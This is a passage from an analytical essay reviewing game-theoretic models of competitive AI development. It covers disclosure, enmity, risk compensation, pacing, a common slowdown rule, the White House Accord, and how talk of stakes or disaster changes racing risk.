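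Emery-Xu and colleagues advise openness while a technology is young and its course uncertain, and more discretion in the final stages. The first half of this advice depends on the doubtful crossover. The second half has better support, because the safety of two states known to be equal is 2/(me), which falls as decisiveness rises. They also suggest offering technology or payments to states that learn they are far behind, to give them a reason to stay out of the race. Without such offers, these states may not stay out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players of a race game tended to develop less safely when they fell behind.

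Capability evaluations test what a system can do. In this model too, states that learn only their own capability never become safer. That result is limited to information about capability, because the states in the model already know exactly how much danger each cut in safety brings. Real developers don't know this, and an evaluation that finds a system evading its controls gives them information about the danger rather than about their place in the race.

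An advocate can therefore ask for evaluations that report hazards and whether a developer has met a safety standard, without ranking who is ahead. The results will still reveal something about developers' progress, since a test showing that a system can design a weapon also shows that its developer is well advanced.

The model also leaves out inspection of precautions, since each state chooses its level of safety once and can't react to what it sees. The findings about disclosure of capability therefore don't count against a treaty under which inspectors check safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that, in Fudenberg and Koh's results, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain when firms can react over time.

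Public warnings that a rival is catching up carry the clearest risk. An advocate who makes the lead look smaller to draw attention to safety may remove the leader's reason to be careful. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that racing prevails when competitors are nearly even. The opposite message, that the rival is far behind, should help if it is true and both sides believe it.

A rival can also do harm by exaggerating its own strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Soviet boasts about missile production in the 1950s pushed the United States into a hurried build-up, because a state takes more risks when it thinks it is behind and can't check.

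Someone who warns that powerful AI is certain to arrive soon by a known route is also telling governments that the race is decisive (m is high), so every small advantage will count. In the table above, increasing m from 5 to 20 raises the risk from 15 to 64 percent with no change in either state's capability. According to the paper, hype about rapid, certain progress may raise risk needlessly if it is unfounded. If it is well founded, keeping quiet may not help for long, since governments can also learn how decisive the race is from their own laboratories.

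In practice, what AI developers know about their rivals is a mixture of the model's information conditions. Rivals can study a deployed system within days, but a developer's internal systems may stay hidden for months, a delay that Fudenberg and Koh include in their model. Developers also choose what to reveal, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues fix the information condition in advance and leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later work. A state has good reason to publish its lead only if the lead is long. Under a voluntary scheme, rivals would therefore probably come to see silence as a sign of a close race and cut safety as much as they would after an admission.

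## Races that unfold over time

In the earlier one-shot models, each player chooses only once. Some of their conclusions, including those about close races and disclosure, no longer hold when players can wait, catch up and respond to each other.

### Deploy now or learn more

Stafford and colleagues model two states that decide each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. A state can deploy any version of the technology up to its own level, and more advanced versions are more likely to win. A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or do neither, in which case the race continues. After each period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and a state that reaches level 3 can win without any danger.

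The risk of disaster depends on how advanced a version a state deploys relative to its knowledge. A state at level 2 makes a bold attempt if it deploys the level-2 version, causing a disaster with probability d. If it deploys the level-1 version, which it understands better, it makes a cautious attempt with a smaller probability of disaster, d′. A laggard at level 1 has no cautious option, so it must either make a bold attempt or wait. The payoffs are those of the first model minus 1, so the winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster gives both −1.

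Suppose both states are at level 2. If both wait, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, so each expects to lose e/2. A cautious attempt ends the race at once with probability p, in victory or disaster. It removes the expected loss of e/2 in those cases but adds a disaster risk of d′. Both states are therefore content to wait only if e × p/2 is at most d′.

Suppose that one state is still at level 1, learning is slow, and the leader makes a cautious attempt in every period. If the laggard waits, it will almost certainly lose, lowering its payoff by slightly more than e. A gamble with its level-1 version also ends the race with probability p, but the danger is d. Gambling is therefore better than waiting roughly when e × p is greater than d. The laggard won't gamble if it has little enmity, however good its technology is, or if its technology hardly ever works, even if it is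 hostile.

The table gives the disaster risk when d is 11 percent, d′ is 1 percent, p is 14 percent, a level-2 version ends the race a quarter of the time, and each state has a 1 percent chance of learning per period. These values are close to those the paper uses to map the two cases.

| Enmity | What the laggard does | Risk with one state ahead | Risk at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Waits | 7% | 7% |
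| 0.9 | Gambles | 41% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the race is about six times as dangerous when one state lags as when the two are tied. If the laggard catches up, it can make the same attempt with far less danger. At 0.5, the tie is slightly more dangerous, but the two risks round to the same figure. The gap is larger when states learn quickly. In another of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and each state has a one-in-four chance of learning per period. If bold attempts are dangerous enough, both states wait while one is ahead, and the risk is about 4 percent. Once the laggard catches up, each state fears that the other will finish first, both make cautious attempts, and the risk rises to about 9 percent.

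A close race is safer than a lopsided one when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, but more dangerous when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak. A capable and hostile laggard can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may try to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

This makes it hard to say whether a policy that widens a lead, as chip export controls might, is safe. Stafford and colleagues note that outsiders could make a dangerous race safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They caution against treating this as general advice and think reducing enmity may work better.

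The findings hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when even the highest level of knowledge carries some danger. With three states, a race between two leaders and one laggard is sometimes the safest. But the reported risks are best cases, because where the model has several equilibria, the paper reports the one with the lowest risk. The model also fixes the speed of learning, so a laggard can't respond by spending more on research. The paper by Stafford and colleagues is still a working paper. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, presents it without naming a journal, and Fudenberg and Koh cited it as a 2022 working paper in September 2026.

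### Safer technology and bolder use

People sometimes respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, an effect known as risk compensation. In Stafford and colleagues' model, this effect can be strong enough to cancel the benefit of safety work.

The next table uses the paper's fast-learning example, where a level-1 version ends the race 50 percent of the time and a level-2 version ends it 95 percent of the time. A cautious attempt has a 5 percent chance of disaster. One state starts a level ahead, and the rows differ in how dangerous a bold attempt is.

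| Danger of a bold attempt | Disaster risk at enmity 0.3 | Disaster risk at enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

At an enmity of 0.3, a danger above about 20 percent deters both states from making bold attempts, so they wait and make only cautious attempts if they tie. Below about 17 percent, both make bold attempts from the start. Research that cut the danger of a bold attempt from 25 percent to 15 would therefore quadruple the race's risk of disaster, and even cutting it to 6 percent would leave the race slightly more dangerous than before.

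At an enmity of 0.6, the states are willing to be bold at higher levels of danger, so the peak is higher. But reducing the danger from 40 percent to 6 percent now lowers the overall risk from 8 percent to 6 percent. Hostile rivals are more likely to use the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help. Between friendlier rivals, safety work must reduce the danger much more before it lowers the overall risk, because their caution already provides much of the protection.

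Higher enmity does not lower the risk in any row. Stafford and colleagues find the same throughout their model, although the effects of most other quantities depend on the circumstances.

They suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small improvements until they add up to a large one, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. The case for a limit on deployment doesn't depend on any of this, since a state that obeys the limit can't respond to safer technology by using it more boldly. Still, this effect occurs only when states are close to changing their minds, and nobody has shown that AI developers are.

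### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to develop their capabilities, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any moment. A higher speed makes capability grow faster, and capability never declines. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than a racing firm's capability. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time) stays the same or rises as the gap between that firm's capability and the threshold grows.

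A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at a lower rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the hazard rate compares with two cutoffs, which are easiest to derive when the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant λ.

When two firms start level with each other and with the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) without danger if both keep pace with safety. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard λ. Racing is better for both firms when λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), and it is then the only lasting outcome from this starting point.

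The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races. Until the rival catches up, the leader alone determines the danger. By slowing to the pace of safety, the leader gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth and removes the hazard λ. If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, slowing down is worthwhile, so constant racing by both firms can't be an equilibrium.

| Hazard rate | Equilibria | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
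|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

When the hazard rate is low, the firms earn more if they all race than if they all pace, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The losses fall on people outside the firms, and the model leaves those losses out of the firms' payoffs. An agreement among firms won't help, since none of them wants one. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that took account of wider losses would find pacing easier.

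Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a trust game. With a discount rate of 3 and a hazard rate of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing 0.345, in units of current profit. But a firm that slows down alone doesn't get the 0.40. In the paper's illustration, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, and 0.3448 if it races straight away.

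In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but then it pauses, or advances only as fast as safety does, and gives up its lead. Both firms then move at the pace of safety. An observer who saw the leader waiting while the laggard raced might think that restraint had failed, but this is how the firms reach joint pacing in the model.

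Pacing is also possible only if the firms haven't gone too far ahead of safety. With a constant hazard rate of 0.9 and the other values above, tied firms pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or six to seven weeks if the unit is a year. Otherwise they race and never stop. The number of weeks is not a forecast, because a discount rate of 3 a year would make the firms extremely impatient, and more patient firms are more willing to pace.

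Two kinds of safety progress have different effects in the model. If safety research advances faster, both cutoffs fall, because the firms give up less growth by keeping pace with safety. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But research that makes it less dangerous to be ahead of safety lowers the hazard rate, which can push the firms towards racing, another form of risk compensation. With g at 0.5, the firms always settle into pacing at a hazard rate of 1.1, but at 0.4 they race forever and a disaster eventually happens.

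### Capabilities that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it, to represent the time a developer's internal systems stay hidden. A rival learns of the system only at deployment. Pacing depends on each firm's threat to race once it sees the other race. A firm that breaks away in secret can therefore race for the whole lag before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it has built up.

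Pacing fails at any lag when the hazard rate is below the lower cutoff, and holds at any lag when it is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, there is a longest lag at which pacing can hold. The figures below come from solving the paper's equation for the same example with a constant hazard rate.

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing holds (units of time) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
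| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

If time is measured in years, firms facing a hazard rate of 0.7 can sustain pacing with a lag of ten weeks but not with one of six months. When the lag is too long, each firm would still prefer joint pacing to a joint race but would gain by cheating, so the trust game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. This is a stronger argument for inspection than the one-shot models can offer, because firms in this model can act on what an inspector finds. But it depends on the hazard rate being in the middle range. The model also has only two firms and assumes they can't influence safety progress. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, but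 they don't work out that case.

### How far a common rule would slow the labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, dated November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much faster rivals go than they would under an agreement, which neither of the models above does. In his model, three AI labs go through a takeoff period, which begins with a system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but it also means more months with dangerous systems in use. A disaster at one lab ruins all three. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

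| Case | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One share for all labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, but with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

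The first row is an assumption. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest for the prize so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. With that setting, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

The common rule nearly halts capability research, but the takeoff still ends after 69 months because, in the model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. For the same reason, a moderate cut achieves little, and halving the research share delays the end of the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22. The labs in the model also earn nothing from serving customers along the way, so the model understates the cost of a long delay.

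Apart from ordinary impatience, racing labs go faster for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and each hopes to win the prize before the others do. The size of each effect depends on which one the calculation removes first. Removing the contest for the prize first cuts the disaster risk from 75 percent to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the labs first take full account of the danger they create, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. The orders give different answers because a lab that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to any gain from speed, including the prize.

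Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent risk of disaster at full speed, a probability that forecasters gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100.

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster risk when labs race | 75% | 25% |
| Disaster risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Takeoff period under the common rule | 69 months | About 48 months |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, if it goes first | 91% | 69% |
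| The same, if it goes second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

In the 25 percent case, the contest is no longer the larger cause on average. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but the model can't reproduce the assumed race at all below about 12 percent. In both cases, a common rule is slower and safer than a race, but how much slower and safer depends heavily on an input whose value nobody knows.

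**Open publication.** If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same knowledge and no lab can get ahead, which removes the contest. Each lab's research also moves the whole industry forward, so each lab weighs all the danger that its research adds. As a result, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this, because releases come late, labs keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The last problem could be serious, because in the model of Stafford and colleagues, openness can raise the risk dramatically by turning a weak laggard into a capable one.

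One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule that binds all three. If it cuts its research share to the level the rule would set, its two rivals slow from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the disaster risk falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. But after a small cut, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times as large as what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. If the prize is less than three times as large, they speed up. In the baseline, it is exactly three times as large.

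### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

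Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. The accord could lower the risk of disaster by increasing safety work, but in Gan's model this benefit is limited. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 percent to about 54 percent. With the same increase in safety work and a common rule on research, the risk would be about 4 percent. Risk compensation appears here too, but it offsets only part of the benefit. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive, faster racing offsets between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

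Turning the accord into law would make its controls binding but would still let each lab choose its own speed. Advocates therefore have reason to ask whether a proposed rule changes what a lab gains by going faster, as well as how carefully the lab works.

The verdict is less secure than it looks, however, because each lab in the model chooses one research share and can't react to the others, so a pledge to slow down is bound to fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a renewed race can support such a pledge, and outside evaluators help by revealing secret progress sooner. The accord's auditors might help in the same way if rivals learned what they found, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. Neither model measures how well the audits would work.

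### What survives from the one-shot models

The earlier conclusion about enmity holds up well in a race with a winner, where states that dread each other's victory have more reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line and no measure of enmity. Its nearest equivalent is β, the harm that a rival's progress does to a firm's profits. A larger β makes pacing easier to sustain, because a joint race is worth less to both firms. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 in the example lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25. The second cutoff doesn't move, so racing remains just as possible. Commercial rivals who hurt each other more may therefore have more reason to make a deal.

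Adding labs still tends to increase the danger. In Gan's model, the risk of disaster is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four or five. If each extra lab also adds a danger of its own, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk rises in every case Gan calculates.

The one-shot models are less reliable on close races and information. In the first model, the leader always takes more care when its lead is longer, and the danger comes from near-ties. Over time, this holds only if the laggard is weak or not very hostile. The one-shot warning about disclosure is also much weaker for firms that can respond to each other, since pacing may depend on firms learning quickly when a rival speeds up. The warning still applies if firms can see each other's progress but cannot or will not reciprocate restraint.

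Sharing the winner's gains also helps in Gan's model, where luck partly decides who wins, whereas *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* assumes that the best performer always wins. When Gan cuts the prize from three times the amount each lab keeps whether or not it wins to just that amount, the research share falls from 50 to about 8 percent and the disaster risk from 75 to 49 percent. A pledge to give away two thirds of the prize would have about the same effect, provided the labs believed the winner would pay and placed no value on the causes that received the money.

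## What the models predict about talk of stakes and of disaster

A pledge to share the prize changes the payoff from losing the race. Public argument can have a similar effect without a pledge, because governments and companies act on their beliefs about victory, defeat and disaster. The models can predict how a message would affect the race if they are solved again with the payoffs it leads players to expect.

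### Turning messages into enmity

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a safe victory is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's safe victory 1 − e. Suppose a team values its own safe victory at V_win, a rival's safe victory at V_rival and a disaster at V_disaster, on any scale it likes. To fit these values to the model, subtract V_disaster from all three and divide by V_win − V_disaster. This changes only the scale, not the team's choices. Victory is now worth 1 and disaster 0, and a rival's victory is worth

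(V_rival − V_disaster) / (V_win − V_disaster).

The model calls this 1 − e, so

e = (V_win − V_rival) / (V_win − V_disaster).

A larger V_win adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator, which brings the fraction closer to 1. A message that AI will be immensely powerful therefore raises enmity even if it never mentions a rival, as long as listeners don't expect the loser to share in the extra value. A message that a disaster would be worse than people think lowers V_disaster, which increases only the denominator, so enmity falls.

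The table gives an example with two teams and µ = 1. The values are illustrative and are not estimates of what any government believes.

| Message that both teams believe | V_win, V_rival, V_disaster | Enmity | Risk, private information | Risk, public information | Risk, capabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 40, 0 | 0.60 | 58% | 48% | 17% |
| AI is twice as valuable to the winner | 200, 40, 0 | 0.80 | 63% | 59% | 38% |
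| The same, plus a warning of disaster | 200, 40, −100 | 0.53 | 57% | 44% | 6% |
| The warning alone | 100, 40, −100 | 0.30 | 49% | 27% | 0% |

The power claim raises the risk in every column. Adding the warning brings the risk below its starting point, though only slightly when information is private. The warning alone lowers the risk much more, so a campaign that makes both claims loses much of the reduction its warning could have achieved. The risk changes least under private information because, with µ at 1, the private risk lies between one third and two thirds at any level of enmity.

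The lower the starting enmity, the more dire a warning must be to cancel a power claim. For each point of value that victory gains, disaster must become (1 − e)/e points worse to keep enmity, e, unchanged. That is two thirds of a point at an enmity of 0.6 and four points at 0.2. Talk of dominance is therefore hardest to undo between rivals on fairly good terms, such as allied governments.

Rhetoric about strategic stakes often adds that a rival's victory would be terrible. Cutting V_rival from 40 to 20 raises enmity to 0.80, the same level as doubling V_win. But if talk of shared benefits leads people to expect cures and economic growth that reach the loser too, so that the values become 200, 140 and 0, enmity falls to 0.30, the same as with the warning alone.

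### When pausing becomes rational

In the first model, a small change in enmity usually produces a small change in safety. In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose either to race or to pause, so a message may have no effect until it reaches a threshold. Four quantities determine the outcome, and each could be changed by a particular kind of talk.

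| Quantity | Meaning | Talk that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (Δ) | How far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and economic weight | "Our rival is catching up" |
| Winner's advantage (W) | How much better a safe victory is than a safe defeat, from 0 to 1 | "Whoever leads will dominate" |
| Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) | How bad a catastrophe is, compared with the value of a safe victory | "Loss of control could end humanity" |
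| Technological uncertainty (σ) | How far luck, rather than capability, decides the race | "The route to superintelligence is known" |

A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. A state that pauses never causes one, but it is slower by 0.15 on the scale used for the capability gap.

The appendix gives equations for how bad a catastrophe must be for each state to switch from racing to pausing. Take two evenly matched states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, and it expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two payoffs are equal when C is about 1.59, so a state that expects its rival to pause should also pause if it believes a catastrophe would be at least that many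 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The threshold falls to 0.81 if W is 0.7, or to 0.76 if W stays at 1 and σ doubles.

Pausing while the rival races is harder to justify. The state that pauses wins only 18 percent of the time, so C must reach about 8.9 before the extra safety makes up for the lower chance of winning. Comparing these thresholds for both states gives four possible worlds. The next table lists the range of C for each, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

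| World | What the states do | C when they are level | C when one leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In the trust world, as in the RAND game, a state needs less confidence that its rival will pause when the cost of disaster (C) is higher. The chance that the rival will pause must be at least 48 percent when C is 3, but only 13 percent when C is 6.

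A warning can also affect the two states unequally. Suppose one state leads by 0.2 and both come to believe that C is 2 rather than 1. The leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing. The risk of catastrophe falls from 15 percent to about 6 percent, but the leader's chance of winning falls from 88 percent to 62 percent. Officials in the leading country may well remember that loss when the next warning arrives.

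W/(1 + C) is the enmity in the first model, so each threshold is also a limit on enmity. A joint pause between level states requires an enmity of about 0.39 or less. In the earlier example, enmity is below this limit only with the warning alone, at 0.30. With the power claim, a joint pause becomes possible only if V_disaster falls to about −214, compared with −55 without it.

In this model, two states that pause still compete, and one of them still builds a superintelligence, but safely. The pause is therefore closer to an agreement on safety standards than to a ban, which would postpone the prize for everyone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds, in an author's reply, that both sides prefer a joint race to a joint pause if the gain from winning exceeds the harm from losing and the chance of doom is very low. Optimism about AI may thus make rivals more careful within a race but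 less willing to stop it.

### A race that disaster does not deter

Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about warnings in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. The model is a preemption game, in which two players each decide when to deploy AGI and gain by deploying before the other. The leader pays a cost I and receives a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, each player loses D. The follower pays nothing to deploy but gets at most a small share of the prize.

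Suppose, again for illustration, that I is 10, V is 100, D is 400, π is 80 percent, and the follower's share is zero. The leader expects 80 from the prize, minus 80 for the risk of disaster and the cost of 10, which leaves −10. The follower expects −80, because it bears the same risk and gets nothing. A player with no rival would leave the system switched off, but if a rival is about to deploy, each player would rather lose 10 than 80, so each tries to go first.

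Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. The lower edge is the prize at which leading becomes better than following. When the follower gets nothing, this is I/π, or 12.5 here. The upper edge is the prize at which deployment is worthwhile in itself, (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or 112.5. If D rises from 400 to 1,000, the upper edge moves to 262.5 and the lower edge stays where it is. Both players lose D no matter who deploys the unsafe system, so D does not affect the comparison between leading and following. Making the disaster look worse therefore does not deter either player, and it widens the range of prizes for which they act against their own interests. Two of the printed proofs contain minor algebra errors, but these results follow directly from the payoffs.

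The conclusion depends on what happens to a player who waits. In this model, the rival deploys at once and with the same danger, so waiting makes a player no safer. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where waiting preserves the peace. If waiting were worth zero in the example, a player would deploy only for a prize above 112.5, and this threshold would rise with D. Tan also distinguishes the model, which assumes the rival will accelerate, from the RAND prisoner's dilemma, which describes a choice made before a race begins. Warnings may therefore still influence governments that think their rival could stop, even if they have no effect on governments that no longer think so.

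Even then, warnings about how likely a disaster is, as opposed to how bad it would be, can still help somewhat in the model. The lower edge, I/π, rises from 12.5 to 25 if both players come to think that the system is only 40 percent likely to be safe. But the effect reverses if each player doubts only the other's system. A player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium equals D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If a player puts its own chance of safety at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, the premium is 40 when D is 400. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the player would deploy even a system that earned it nothing.

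Here a more frightening disaster does speed up the race. Tan sees this pattern in AI companies whose leaders justify competing at the frontier by saying they are more cautious than their rivals. Warning that the technology is dangerous in careless hands encourages each listener to assume that someone else is the careless one. To avoid this, advocates would have to argue that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, including their own government and the companies it favours.

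Tan's most promising remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives about 47 percent of the prize. A penalty paid only by the player who deploys would also work, but it would have to equal twice the cost of global ruin, and Tan acknowledges that nobody could post that much money in advance.

### Is the winner's advantage decisive?

These models take the size of the winner's advantage as an input, and strategic-stakes rhetoric is largely a claim about that size. The extreme version is that AGI or superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. If this is true, a state that loses the race loses its independence, which gives a cautious government a serious argument for racing.

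Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct that argument before criticizing it. Its premises are that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it brings a decisive advantage, that a country's safety depends on who builds it first, and that somebody else is racing or is about to. If the rival will race anyway, most of the danger already exists, so joining the race adds little to it and greatly reduces the chance of subjugation. Supporters add that speed helps safety in some ways, since researchers need capable systems to study and may be able to use them as assistants.

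In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that cares above all about its own survival and considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, accepting a 10 percent chance of human extinction. But the 20 percent is only a belief about a rival. An agreement with inspections that lowered this estimate below 10 percent would reverse the decision, while a speech asserting that China is racing could raise it.

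Their main objection is that a decisive advantage, even if it is possible, would bring other dangers. A system that could defeat a nuclear power would have to neutralise its ability to retaliate, which would give that power reason to attack the project before it was finished. To avoid an attack, the leading state would have to hide the project, which is unlikely to work at that scale, or keep the race so close that its rival still hoped to win, which would leave no time for caution. Spies could also close the gap by stealing the system. An advantage over every army probably requires a sudden jump in capability, which is when control methods are most likely to fail and when losing control would do the most damage. Even a controlled system would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

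In the enmity formula, Katzke and Futerman's argument means that anyone who raises V_win − V_rival because AI is decisive must also lower V_disaster and V_win itself. They don't estimate how likely loss of control is, so they show that decisive AI would bring large dangers as well as a large prize, but not that the dangers would be larger. They also assume that states seek only security. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake might still prefer a successful race to joint restraint.

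Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt the premise. Proponents of racing seem to imagine a level of AI that defeats even systems just one level below it. But progress may be gradual, so that domination would require a lead of perhaps fifteen levels. Such a lead is difficult to build if returns to computing power diminish, because pushing the frontier then costs more than catching up. Laggards can also copy a competitor's model by training on its outputs, steal it, or sabotage the leader's data centres. Earlier general-purpose technologies were slow to produce military dominance, and robotics, which would have to supply the weapons, is progressing slowly.

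Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI systems could soon improve themselves so fast that a small lead becomes a huge one, but they argue that such speed would also make it less likely that any human government stayed in control of the result. They don't describe any of their points as conclusive.

Some of the disagreement is about weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* contrasts fears that AI could find hidden submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence with the view of the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. But even if Fearon is right, a government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might be quick to strike in a crisis.

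Both objections support lower enmity, but Katzke and Futerman's is riskier to use in a campaign. It begins by granting that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in history, and a listener who takes in only that premise has heard the case for racing. Denying that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage avoids this problem by lowering W directly. But it may also make officials less interested in AI policy of any kind, which is presumably why advocates are tempted to claim that superintelligence would be so powerful.

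### What listeners take from a message

All the calculations above assume that every player hears the whole message and believes it. In the first example, a government might instead accept the power claim, so that V_win doubles, but only part of the warning. Enmity then falls below its starting value of 0.60 only if the government accepts more than two thirds of the warning. It will probably accept less, because people in government can picture defeat by a rival from their own history and training, whereas loss of control has no precedent. Ministries and companies can also use claims about national power to request things such as money or lighter regulation, while a warning mostly gives them reasons to hold back.

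The same people often talk about both the stakes of winning and the risk of disaster. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Roussel and colleagues recount. Two of them, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have also said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries reaching AGI first, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. An official can act on either statement and cite the same authorities. President Trump's September 2026 statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", included only the claim about power.

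Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective quantity that both states know. They leave unequal beliefs about C to later work, but suspect that these would affect when a moratorium is rational. They nevertheless argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, new government institutions and opinion polls, including one from 2023 in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI posed risks to humanity. However, their examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024, and a poll like this one measures whether people are worried, not how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with losing to China. The threshold in the model depends on that comparison, and also on the views of the few people who decide a country's AI policy. Roussel and colleagues note that these people also compete over elections and positions, which may reward a short-term lead.

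Public messages also reach the other side. When an American advocate tells Congress that AI will decide the century, Chinese officials can read the testimony and may conclude that Washington is about to race whatever China does. In the trust world, that belief alone can restart the race. A warning of disaster may be less persuasive abroad, since a foreign government can dismiss it as an attempt to slow its country down. None of the models includes a speaker whose motives the audience might doubt.

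## What the models predict about export controls

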